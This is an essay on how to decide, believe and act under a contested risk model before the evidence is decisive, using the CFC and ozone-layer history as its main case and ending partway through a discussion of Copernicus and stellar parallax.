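# Acting on a contested risk model before the evidence is decisive

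## What it means to decide before the evidence is in

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide whether to guard against a serious harm that nobody has yet observed. They must rely on a risk model, which is an account of how the harm could come about, from which people infer how likely or how large it is. The model may be a set of equations, a computer simulation or a plain argument. It is contested when informed people disagree about it given the evidence now available. Decisive evidence, which would lead nearly all informed people to settle on one answer, may be years away or may never come. Philosophers of science and decision theorists have long asked how to act in the meantime, and the history of the ozone layer illustrates the problem almost date by date.

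### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that industry began to use in the 1930s. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, former chief ozone negotiator Benedick (2005) describes them as stable, nontoxic, nonflammable and fairly cheap. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases went. They found nothing in the lower atmosphere that breaks CFCs down. The gases therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

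Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, a magazine article written soon afterwards, estimated that each chlorine atom destroys roughly 10,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs nearly all the sunlight at the wavelengths that damage living tissue, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and possibly harm crops and marine life.

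All this came from laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Accounts of the original forecast also differ. Resources gives 7 to 13 percent within 15 years, while the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives an eventual 20 to 30 percent. Molina and Rowland counted only reactions between gases because chemists knew almost nothing about reactions on particles in the stratosphere, and they acknowledged this omission.

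The industry objected to both the science and the cost. A spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, called the evidence speculative and warned of massive dislocation in an $8 billion industry with some 200,000 workers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (1975). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy, adds that the company asked for two or three years' delay while research went on, and pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. A federal task force wanted to put the burden of proof on those who doubted the theory, and proposed ending all uses that released the two main CFCs unless concrete proof against it turned up within two and a half years (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

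In September 1976, the National Academy of Sciences gave a best estimate of about 7 percent for the eventual ozone loss if releases continued at the 1973 rate, with a range of 2 to 20 percent (Physics Today, *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*, 1976). It advised the government to take up to two more years before regulating. It calculated that a two-year delay would change the depletion at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1 percent. Federal agencies began announcing phase-outs within a month anyway. In *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, Train (1976), head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argued that the work had to start at once because final rules would take two years to write. The two positions were closer than they looked, since both allowed about two years before final rules.

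In March 1978 the agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC sprays, although nobody had yet detected a loss of ozone. Manufacture of CFCs for most aerosols stopped that October, with exemptions for products such as some inhaled medicines (EPA, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*, 1978). EPA (1993) later estimated that the ban removed nearly half of US CFC consumption. European producers continued to sell CFCs for aerosols.

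Then the case for concern seemed to weaken. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Academy's estimate had first risen to 16.5 percent, and also described a British government report that doubted whether such figures meant much. The estimate then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). EPA had proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond aerosols, but the pressure to do so faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In March 1985 delegates from 43 nations met in Vienna and agreed only to study the problem further.

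Two months later, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen to about 40 percent below its 1960s level. The finding was a shock because recent assessments had suggested that changes would stay small for at least another decade. Speaking of the models then in use, Rowland told the Los Angeles Times, "The chemistry's not there." According to Benedick, programmers had set satellite computers to reject readings that far below the expected range as errors.

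Benedick recalls that most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The evidence was still inconclusive when the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). They committed to halving CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s.

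Research aircraft were flying over Antarctica that same month. On 23 August their instruments had shown little relation between ozone and chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. Data published by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) show that by 16 September, the day of the signing, ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. The scientists announced preliminary findings two weeks later. One of them has since recalled on NOAA's website that the results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting, which is hard to reconcile with Benedick's dates. The negotiators did have some new evidence from *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987), which JPL, a NASA laboratory, had published on 10 September. But the evidence that ended the dispute came in March 1988, fourteen years after the prediction, ten after the US ban and six months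 after the treaty. An international panel then reported small but significant ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere and linked both these losses and the hole to CFCs and related gases.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether a risk model is right, what to believe about it now, and what to do now are separate questions. People arguing over CFCs often treated them as one, so they used "unproven" as a reason both to doubt the theory and to take no action on spray cans.

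The date does not affect whether the model is right. Chlorine destroyed ozone in 1974 just as it did in 1988. But a model can be partly right. Molina and Rowland had the reaction cycle right, but the models of 1984 lacked the particle chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole, so they badly understated the loss there.

What one should believe does depend on the date, because it depends on the evidence. Someone who followed the Academy in 1984 would have expected a loss of 2 to 4 percent some time in the next century. That person was badly wrong about Antarctica and had done nothing foolish. "Being mistaken is not the same as being unreasonable," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) puts it. It can happen in the other direction too. In the early 1970s scientists suspected that exhaust from supersonic aircraft would thin the ozone layer, a threat that Mégie (2006),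 in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, says later proved scientifically unfounded. (Belief is also only one attitude among several: people use or develop theories that they do not believe.)

What one should do depends not only on what one believes but also on the stakes, the cost of a remedy and the time available. DuPont is the clearest example. In September 1986 the company came out for worldwide limits on CFC emissions, while insisting that the uncertainties remained large and that current emissions posed no immediate danger. It said it had earlier thought waiting was safe because it believed that research would give answers fairly soon and that production was not growing. Now production was rising again and the answers might take decades. The company also had financial motives. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that CFCs earned it little by then, and that it expected substitutes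 to sell at five to ten times the price. But the argument is sound regardless of who makes it, and it doesn't require the theory to be proved.

The same three questions apply to models of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Informed people disagree about whether those models are right, and developers and governments have to choose safeguards while the disagreement lasts.

### Credence, Bayes's rule and expected value

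Two simple tools help to keep belief and action apart. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes's rule gives the credence a person should have after learning something new. Write H for the claim, E for the new evidence, and P(H | E) for the credence in H after learning E. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

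The part before the division sign is the chance that H is true and E turns up. The part in brackets is the chance that E turns up whether or not H is true.

Suppose that someone in the late 1970s has a credence of 0.3 that CFCs will seriously deplete the ozone layer, and then a worldwide survey finds no loss. (The credences here are invented.) If the claim is true, the loss so far should be about 0.5 percent, according to Resources, and natural swings of 5 percent either way would hide it. So say the survey would find no loss 95 percent of the time if the claim is true, and 99 percent of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives a new credence of (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.7) ≈ 0.29, which is almost unchanged. If the survey could have detected a real loss nine times in ten, the same result would have cut the credence to 0.04.

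In the 1970s, the industry often pointed out that nobody had measured a decline in ozone. This was true, but it carried little weight because one would expect the same if Molina and Rowland were right.

The prior is the credence that goes into the rule, before the new evidence. Someone who began at 0.6 would be at 0.59 after the weak survey, so the two people would disagree about as much as before. On the Bayesian view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both may be reasonable, because what it is reasonable to believe depends on the prior as well as the evidence. Models stay contested partly because weak evidence changes people's credences only slightly.

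An option's expected value depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a ban might cause a certain loss of 10 units and fully prevent a harm of 100 units, if the harm is real. At a credence of 0.29, doing nothing has an expected loss of 29 units, so the ban is the better choice even for someone who thinks the model is probably false. If the harm were only 20 units, the expected loss from doing nothing would be 5.8 units at the same credence, and the ban would not be worthwhile.

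American regulators reasoned in roughly this way about CFCs, though without the arithmetic. Deodorants, antiperspirants and hair sprays accounted for over half of worldwide CFC releases and were easy to give up. Home refrigeration accounted for less than 1 percent and mattered to health. The same level of confidence in the theory therefore supported banning the sprays while waiting to act on refrigerators.

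The toy calculation simplifies a lot by assuming that the ban works perfectly, that everyone can agree on a figure like 0.29, and that the only choice is between acting now and never acting.

### Why slow harms are hard

CFCs left very little room to try something, watch the effect and correct it, as people often can when a risk gives quick feedback. Mégie, a French atmospheric scientist, puts the average delay between producing the gases and their effect on ozone at about ten years. The first trends scientists detected in the mid-1980s reflected less than a quarter of what industry had already emitted, so most of the damage was already on its way by then.

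CFCs also could not be taken back once they were released. They last from decades to centuries in the atmosphere, and Mégie expected chlorine to stay above its critical level until about 2050. The ozone layer will recover in time, but the damage is irreversible on any timescale that matters to the people affected.

The worst problem for a policy of watching and waiting was that the damage did not build up smoothly. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about three times that with no visible effect on ozone. Past 2 parts per billion, the springtime ozone layer collapsed. DuPont had pledged to stop once research demonstrated a significant threat, but with a threshold like this one, the clearest demonstration was the ozone hole itself.

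The Academy's advice that delay would do little harm rested on models with no such threshold, and it concerned a delay of two years, whereas worldwide limits took eleven. Mégie estimated that if the world had halved CFC production in 1978 and halved it again within a decade, chlorine would have leveled off at about 1.9 parts per billion and the ozone hole could have been avoided. He estimated that this would have cost about 13 percent more than the actual cost of roughly $256 billion, or about 3 percent more if one gives more weight to costs and savings far in the future. These estimates rely on hindsight, since nobody in 1978 knew that there was a threshold or where it lay.

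## Believing, accepting, using and pursuing a theory

DuPont called the evidence against CFCs speculative, but for some years it also funded research on substitutes. This was consistent, because a person or company can hold several attitudes toward the same theory at once. Philosophers have worked out most of the differences between these attitudes, but they seem to have said less about the attitude that best fits the research on substitutes.

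### Belief and acceptance

The best-known distinction between belief and acceptance comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). By his definitions, quoted in Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, people believe something if they are disposed to feel that it is true when the matter comes up. They accept it if they adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. People can choose what to accept, but they can't simply decide to believe something, such as that the Blue Jays will win the pennant. Cohen gives the example of a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty but argues in court from the premise that he is innocent.

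In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) tied acceptance to particular situations. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, quotes Bratman's four contrasts between belief and acceptance. Belief stays the same across contexts, aims at truth, is not normally under direct control, and ought to form a consistent whole with a person's other beliefs. What people accept can change with the context and can depend on practical reasons that aren't evidence of truth. They can choose it, and it need not agree with what they accept elsewhere. In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a building project gets a price range from each subcontractor and budgets for the top of every range. She doesn't believe every job will cost that much, but running out of money halfway would be worse than having some left over. The top figures are therefore a sensible premise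 for the budget, though not for a bet on the final cost.

For the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything people can observe (Park 2015, *Accepting Our Best Scientific Theories*). It also requires committing to use the theory's concepts to approach new phenomena (Cabrera, *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*). A physicist could accept a theory of electrons in this sense and remain undecided about whether electrons exist.

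All three philosophers allow people to rely on a claim more strongly than they believe it, but they require very different amounts of evidence. Cohen's lawyer needs none, while van Fraassen's physicist needs a theory that fits every observation, a standard most contested risk models can't meet.

### Accepting, using and pursuing

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, made a different distinction in 1977. In the "context of acceptance", scientists ask whether they may treat a theory as if it were true. In the "context of pursuit", they ask whether it deserves more work. His reason for the distinction was historical. As the essay *What Should We Do in Science?* recounts, he observed that every new line of research starts out less acceptable than its established rivals, so if scientists worked only on theories they accepted, no new theory would get started.

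Barseghyan and Shaw (2017), in *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates on Scientific Change?*, added use and defined all three:

- A community accepts a theory when it takes it as the best available description of its domain. It need not think the theory absolutely true.
- It uses a theory when it takes it to be an adequate tool for some practical purpose, such as engineering, teaching or informing policy.
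- It pursues a theory when it considers it worth developing further.

From here on, "acceptance" has this meaning, and "taking as a premise" stands for what Cohen and Bratman describe.

Electrical engineers use Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, because it is much simpler than Maxwell's equations, the fuller theory of electricity and magnetism. Around 1400, astronomers accepted a picture of the heavens as nested orbs but rarely calculated with it. They used more complicated versions of Ptolemy's system for navigation and astrology, though they did not generally accept them. James Clerk Maxwell pursued his kinetic theory, which explains the behavior of gases by the motion of their molecules, without accepting it. Physicists likewise neither accept nor use string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, but many of them work on it.

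Any combination of the three is possible, and people can take different attitudes to different parts of a theory. Physicists accept the particles of the standard model but only use the "collapse" of the wave function, because they disagree about whether it describes a real process. Someone in 1976 could have accepted the two chlorine reactions and used the Academy's forecast of a 7 percent loss only as a working figure. Barseghyan and Shaw also distinguish theories that a community has rejected, such as the phlogiston theory of burning, from theories that it has never accepted. A contested model has usually never been accepted, so calling it discredited is an overstatement.

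The taxonomy describes what scientists do but leaves open when they are right to do it. It helps explain some long quarrels. In one of them, according to Barseghyan and Shaw, Imre Lakatos was talking about acceptance and Paul Feyerabend about pursuit. Cabrera finds a similar confusion in the dispute over string theory. Testing the theory directly would need energies far beyond those of any particle accelerator, and it has about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, with no known way to tell which one corresponds to our universe. The physicist Lee Smolin blames groupthink for string theory's popularity. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, thinks instead that string theorists have adopted new ways of assessing theories without experiment. He cites the lack of alternatives, the unexpected connections the theory reveals, and the past success of similar theories.

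Cabrera replies that these are reasons to work on string theory, and that both sides have mistaken them for reasons to believe it. He is right that words like "trust" and "viable" hide the difference. But he may go too far, because the success of similar theories could also be evidence that string theory is true. If theories with this kind of background have often turned out to be true, then by Bayes's rule one's credence in the next should go up somewhat.

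### What makes a theory worth pursuing

Whether a theory is worth pursuing can't depend only on how likely it is to be true. Cabrera points out that a scientist may sensibly investigate ten rival hypotheses to find out which is true, though it would be irrational to believe all ten. Researchers can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false, or an inconsistent theory that they hope to repair.

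The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of which hypotheses to test as a question of economy, because there are so many and checking each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, turns this into a standard based on how much researchers can expect to learn from pursuing a hypothesis and whether pursuing it is an efficient use of their resources. The likelihood that the hypothesis is true is one of several factors that matter.

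Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop Peirce's idea in more detail. The expected gain from a project depends on how valuable its possible results are and how likely it is to reach them, and one weighs this gain against the cost. A simplified version with two possible results looks like this:

Net value of pursuit = p × (value of confirming the idea) + (1 − p) × (value of refuting it) − cost

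Here p is the chance that the work will confirm the idea. Suppose that a bold idea has a 5 percent chance, that confirming it would be worth 200 units and refuting it 2, and that the work costs 8. The net value is 10 + 1.9 − 8 = 3.9. Now take a safe idea with a 95 percent chance and the same cost, where confirmation would be worth only 5 units because nearly everyone expects it, and refutation 60. The net value is 4.75 + 3 − 8 = −0.25. So the idea that is probably false is worth pursuing, and the one that is probably true is not. (These numbers are invented, and Duerr and Fischer doubt that people can usually put figures on such judgments.)

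A search is worthwhile at any credence p if confirmation and refutation are each worth more than its cost. For example, from the 1980s on, physicists expected to learn a great deal from looking for the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard model predicted, whether they found it or ruled it out. Duerr and Fischer call this a "no-lose" case.

The expected gain from studying a risk model may justify the effort, but another project may still deserve the next grant more. If two projects take equal effort, the one with the higher expected gain should come first, and if their expected gains are equal, the one that takes less effort should. Usually they differ in both respects, and someone has to weigh the difference in gain against the difference in effort.

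Duerr and Fischer estimate the gains before the work is done by looking at the qualities that philosophers call theoretical virtues. These include fit with the evidence, explanatory power, the ability to connect separate phenomena, consistency, coherence with other knowledge, fertility and simplicity. A theory must already have the relevant virtues to merit acceptance, but it merits pursuit if one can reasonably expect it to develop them. More virtues also count towards pursuit than towards acceptance. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is a sign of truth, for example, but a simple theory is easier to work on.

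The virtues also help in judging costs, by which Duerr and Fischer mean the mental effort of an ideal scientist and the benefits lost by neglecting other ideas. If a theory has many links to established science, researchers can borrow results. An analogy with a familiar field can provide ready-made methods, and some theories come with a fairly clear plan for what to try next. This definition of costs leaves out money and equipment, which a funding agency would have to add.

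By these standards Molina and Rowland's idea was a strong candidate in 1974. It built on known laboratory chemistry, it pointed to substances that people could look for in the stratosphere, and an answer either way would have been useful to industry and regulators.

On Duerr and Fischer's account, the person making these judgments needs current scientific knowledge and should be impartial. She weighs the virtues against one another, checks her weights against theories she regards as outstanding achievements, and adjusts both until they fit together and fit her general view of science. Competent judges can still disagree after doing this. The method requires people to give reasons for their choices, but it may not settle a dispute between people who admire different kinds of science.

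It does improve on Laudan's own test, which was how fast a theory has recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer note that general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 and then revived. A theory may progress slowly only because few people are working on it.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw takes a more radical objection from Feyerabend. Research can overturn the knowledge that people used to judge whether it was promising, so perhaps they can tell only afterwards what was worth pursuing. *What Should We Do in Science?* offers a reasonable reply. Nobody knows whether fusion power will become commercially useful, but people can estimate whether an expensive fusion experiment is likely to answer the question. This reply works well when there is a definite experiment to assess, but it helps less with a young theory that nobody yet knows how to test.

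### Relying on a theory one doubts

Acting on a theory without believing it can look dishonest, or too hard to keep up for long. The honesty problem comes up in a debate between the philosophers Gregory Dawes and Seungbae Park. In *Belief is Not the Issue*, Dawes argues that scientists ought to accept the best available explanation but have no duty to believe it, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of yet. By acceptance he means taking a claim as a premise wherever it applies, with the aim of gaining knowledge, so Cohen's lawyer doesn't count as accepting a claim. A physicist may accept quantum mechanics in this sense while suspecting that some hidden variable would remove its uncertainty.

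Park objects that knowledge requires belief, so people who merely accept their best theories will never know anything by means of them. He also thinks that a premise loses its force if the speaker doesn't believe it. If Einstein had admitted that he didn't believe spacetime was curved near massive objects, his critics would not have bothered to check his eclipse prediction. Park also considers it unethical to explain something with a theory one doesn't believe. He compares people who do this to a tobacco company's lawyer who doubts the company's innocence but tells the court that radon caused the plaintiff's cancer.

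The point about knowledge is correct but is a weak objection, since scientists can come to believe a theory later if the evidence arrives. Many scientists may also believe that their theories are approximately true, as Park suggests, without believing every detail. His point about persuasion is weaker still. He concedes that critics would believe a prediction from a theory with a good record even if the speaker didn't believe the theory, and in that case the evidence persuades them. The eclipse would have been worth observing even if Einstein had doubted his theory.

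The charge of insincerity is more serious. An official whose credence in the ozone theory was 0.3 would have misled the public by announcing that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. But she could have said that the theory might well be right, that spray cans would do great harm if it was, and that the risk justified a ban. Park considers a similar reply and objects that it describes an explanation without giving one. Perhaps it does, but the official only has to justify a ban, and an honest description is enough for that, provided she tells people how confident she is.

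There is some psychological support for the worry that acceptance without belief is hard to keep up. Soter argues in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that to reason from a claim they don't believe, people have to notice wherever their usual belief would affect their thinking, block it, and redirect the thought. This takes continuing effort, and people are likely to slip when they are distracted. Assuming for one lunch that an unpunctual friend will arrive on time is fairly easy, but a parent will find it much harder to go on accepting what a child says about something important while believing that it is a lie. The problem is therefore real for private thinking about a broad subject, but it should be smaller where people can write the premise down. The builder with the top prices in her budget has less to remember, and a regulation still applies on days when the official has doubts.

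### Hedging

Hedging means taking a protective measure because a model might be true, without treating it as true. For example, a householder buys fire insurance because there might be a fire and she could not afford the loss. She doesn't believe that her house will burn down, nor does she plan on the premise that it will, since she leaves her furniture inside.

Bratman's builder comes close to hedging, but she treats the highest prices as the ones she will pay. A builder who budgeted for the most likely prices and kept some money in reserve would be hedging. The difference affects how much to spend. If a ban would fully prevent a harm of 100 units, as in the earlier example, someone who takes it as a premise that the harm is coming should be willing to spend up to 100 units on the ban, while a hedger with a credence of 0.29 should spend no more than 29. "Act as if it were true" is therefore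 bad advice for someone who only wants to hedge.

There is some reason to count hedging as a kind of use. Barseghyan and Shaw count informing policy as a use, and to choose a sensible hedge, people have to reason with the model about what would help if it were true. For example, banning CFC sprays makes sense as a protection only on the theory that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere.

But a person who uses a theory counts on it to be accurate enough for the job. If Ohm's law gave an engineer badly wrong currents, it would have failed as a tool. A householder who insures against fire has made no such mistake if her house never burns, and she probably expected to get nothing back for her premiums. Hedging against a model can be a good decision even if the model turns out to be false and the person thought so all along. People can also hedge against incompatible models. A farmer who can't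 tell whether the summer will be very wet or very dry might dig both drains and a reservoir, but she could not use both forecasts to calculate how much rain will fall.

Lennertz's work suggests that hedging might also reduce to accepting a precise probability. He argues that people whose credence is vague can act by accepting one, such as a 40 percent chance of rain. Even so, hedgers would be accepting a claim about how likely the model is, which they can do without accepting the model. Often they don't need a precise figure at all. In one of his examples, someone in a $3,000 suede coat has a credence in rain that spans 10 to 80 percent, and every figure in that range supports taking an umbrella.

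DuPont's research on substitutes makes sense as a hedge too. The company could think the ozone theory was probably wrong and still want something to sell if regulators banned CFCs.

### What each attitude requires of the evidence

| Attitude | What the evidence has to support | Can one take it towards incompatible theories? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The theory is true, or very probably true | No |
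| Acceptance | The theory describes its domain better than any available rival | Not for the same domain |
| Use | The theory is accurate enough for the task | Yes, for different tasks |
| Pursuit | Working on the theory should teach enough to repay the effort | Yes |
| Hedging | The harm is likely enough and bad enough to justify the cost of a measure that would help | Yes |

Because the requirements differ, a theory can be worth studying before it is established, or when it is probably false. If scientists studied only established theories, no theory could become established, because nobody would collect the evidence. If at most one of Cabrera's ten rival hypotheses can be true, their average probability is no more than 10 percent, yet all ten may be worth testing. Scientists also study some models that they know to be false. Duerr and Fischer mention a model of social segregation in which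 Thomas Schelling deliberately distorts how people behave.

A theory can be useful without being true. Astronomers in 1400 predicted the positions of the planets with tables based on a false, Earth-centred model. People can also have reason to take precautions against a risk without accepting that the harm will occur, as they do when they buy fire insurance. A precaution therefore does not show that the theory behind it is established, or that the people who took it believe the theory. For example, the 1978 US ban on CFCs in most aerosol sprays did not show that the theory of ozone depletion was established, or even that the officials who issued the ban believed it.

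The attitudes are still connected, because the same evidence bears on all of them. A result that makes a risk model more probable normally strengthens the case for hedging against the risk it describes, and early success is often a good reason to continue the research. But evidence for a theory can also weaken the case for pursuing it. For example, the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 gave physicists stronger grounds to believe it existed, but also meant they no longer needed to search for it.

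## A theory's merit and what was rational to accept at the time

A theory's merit is how true, accurate or fruitful it is, whatever anyone can tell at the time. Merit doesn't change with the date, but the case for accepting a theory or working on it does. A theory may be true for a century before anyone has good grounds for accepting it, and a false one may fit nearly everything people have observed. Long disputes over whether the Earth moves, and later over whether the continents do, show how much a theory's merit can differ from the case for accepting it. They also show how hard it is to judge the people involved once one knows the answer.

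### Four kinds of evidence

The American philosopher Peter Achinstein separates four things that people mean by "evidence". Newman (2012), in *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, gives one of his examples. On Monday a doctor sees spots on Sam's belly and takes them as evidence of measles. On Friday, tests show that Sam has a rare virus instead, which produces the same spots in 1 percent of cases. Whether the spots were evidence of measles depends on the concept one has in mind:

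- Subjective evidence is whatever somebody takes to be evidence. The spots qualified because the doctor thought they did.
- Evidence relative to an epistemic situation is what a person could reasonably take as evidence, given her beliefs and her ability to reason from them. The spots qualified on Monday, when the doctor had no test results.
- Potential evidence has to be a real sign of the hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes, but the hypothesis may turn out to be false. Spots like these usually do mean measles, so they qualify.
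- Veridical evidence also requires the hypothesis to be true. Sam didn't have measles, so his spots were never veridical evidence of it.

In full, a fact e is veridical evidence for a hypothesis h, given background information b, if it meets four conditions:

1. The hypothesis, the fact and the background information are true.
2. An explanation really does link h to e.
3. Given e and b, the probability of such a link is greater than 1/2.
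4. Logic alone is not enough to get from e to h.

The link exists if one of the two correctly explains the other, or if something else explains both.

Achinstein thinks that scientists want veridical evidence and shouldn't settle for less. One of his main examples is Heinrich Hertz, who passed cathode rays between electrically charged plates in 1883. The rays didn't bend, so Hertz concluded that they carried no charge. In 1897 J. J. Thomson repeated the experiment with a better vacuum and the rays did bend, because there was no longer enough gas in the tube to mask the effect. Leplin writes in *Philosophy of Science Matters* that, on Achinstein's view, Hertz had bad luck and never had real evidence, however reasonable he was to think he did.

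Several critics object that nobody can tell at the time whether evidence is veridical. Philip Kitcher compares the concept to advice to believe the truth, with no hint about how to recognize it. Achinstein replies that he is defining a word, and that recognizing evidence is the scientists' job. Newman doubts that Achinstein has shown which concept scientists want. It seems unnecessary to choose between the two concepts, since veridical evidence bears on a theory's merit and evidence relative to a situation bears on what people could reasonably accept.

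Achinstein's threshold of 1/2 is a bigger difficulty. Leplin points to a passage in which Darwin seems to regard the classification of species as real but inconclusive evidence for branching evolution. Achinstein can't allow this, because on his definition evidence must justify belief. A finding that raised someone's credence in a risk model from 0.05 to 0.3 would not count as evidence for it, though it could easily justify a hedge. Bayes's rule handles such cases better, because it gives weight to any finding that is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

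### The doctor and the three drugs

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson made a parallel point about action, with a case that Feldman retells. Dr. Jill can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his illness without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

Suppose for illustration that relief is worth 80 units, a full cure 100, and death −1,000. Drug A has an expected value of 80. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would turn out better. If a laboratory later finds that B was the cure, nobody can fairly blame her for withholding it. A colleague who had prescribed B and cured John would still have been reckless.

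The US ban on CFC sprays in 1978 was rather like drug A. A wider ban would have been better if the ozone theory was right, and no ban would have been best if it was wrong, so officials could know in advance that another policy would turn out to have been better. This doesn't count against a moderate measure, but it does mean that people will always be able to criticize one afterwards.

Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical gain nothing by switching from actual to expected results. He may well be right about a complete theory of morality, but Dr. Jill's choice is much simpler, and almost any plausible figures give the same answer.

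### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing time limit

Scientists in the middle of a dispute also want to know which side is doing better. The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test they could apply while the dispute was still going on. He applied it to research programmes, which are series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. In Earth-centered astronomy, for example, supporters could add and adjust circles as long as the Earth stayed at rest.

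In Barseghyan and Shaw's account, a change to a programme is progressive if it adds new testable content, if observations confirm at least some of it, and if the change follows the programme's own plan for development. If the change fails to meet any of these conditions, the programme is degenerating. Chemists made a progressive change after 1985 when they added reactions on cloud particles to the ozone models. The revised theory implied high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the ozone hole, and research aircraft found them there.

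Lakatos thought scientists could rationally stay with a research programme after a run of poor results, even once a rival had overtaken it, because it might recover. He asked only that everyone keep an honest public record of each programme's successes and failures.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend replied that such standards have force only with a time limit. If it is unwise to drop a faulty new theory because it may improve, it is equally unwise to drop a declining one, because it may recover. Without a time limit, the standards forbid nothing, and Feyerabend called them a "verbal ornament". If Barseghyan and Shaw are right that Lakatos was discussing which theories to accept and Feyerabend which to pursue, they largely agreed that scientists may work on whatever they like.

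This clarifies a lot, but it is a little too charitable a reading of Lakatos. He also wrote that journals should reject papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should not fund them. Barseghyan and Shaw treat the remark as a lapse. But pursuing a programme costs money, as they admit, so a rule about funding in practice limits what people can pursue.

Feyerabend was right that a score doesn't settle what to do next, though a funder can judge the next piece of work without needing a general time limit. He also had a good reason for supporting unpopular theories. Scientists tend to set aside observations that don't fit until a rival theory explains them, so work on a theory hardly anyone accepts can help test the one nearly everyone accepts.

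### Does the Earth move? 1543 to 1838

When Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Sun was at the center of the universe, his predictions were no better than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centered system, which was then some 1,400 years old. Both men built the planets' paths from circles on circles. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* (Lagerros, 2017), an essay on the LessWrong forum, reports that Copernicus counted 34 circles in an early manuscript.

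Copernicus's theory did have one advantage. Planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards for a while. Ptolemy gave each planet an extra circle to produce this, and the timing always happened to match the motion of the Sun. If the Earth is a planet too, this match is no longer a coincidence. Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, much as a slower car seems to slip back when you pass it.

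Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves conflicted with the physics of his day. If the Earth spins, a stone dropped from a tower should apparently land far to the west, because the ground moves east while the stone falls. At Pisa the ground moves at about 335 meters a second and a fall from the Leaning Tower takes 3.4 seconds, so by this reasoning the stone should land more than a kilometer from the tower. Nobody in 1543 had a good theory of why it doesn't. Copernicus's idea was worth pursuing, and astronomers could use his methods to calculate, but they had little reason to accept that the Earth moved.

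In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe made the most accurate observations yet. In some places they fitted Copernicus's system worse than Ptolemy's. Tycho also looked for stellar parallax, the small yearly shift that nearby stars should show if the Earth moves, and found none. Copernicus had argued that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible.

That answer led to a serious problem with the size of the stars. To the naked eye, and in early telescopes, stars appear to have a measurable width. At any given distance, simple geometry gives:

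width of star ÷ width of Earth's orbit = apparent width of star ÷ yearly shift of star

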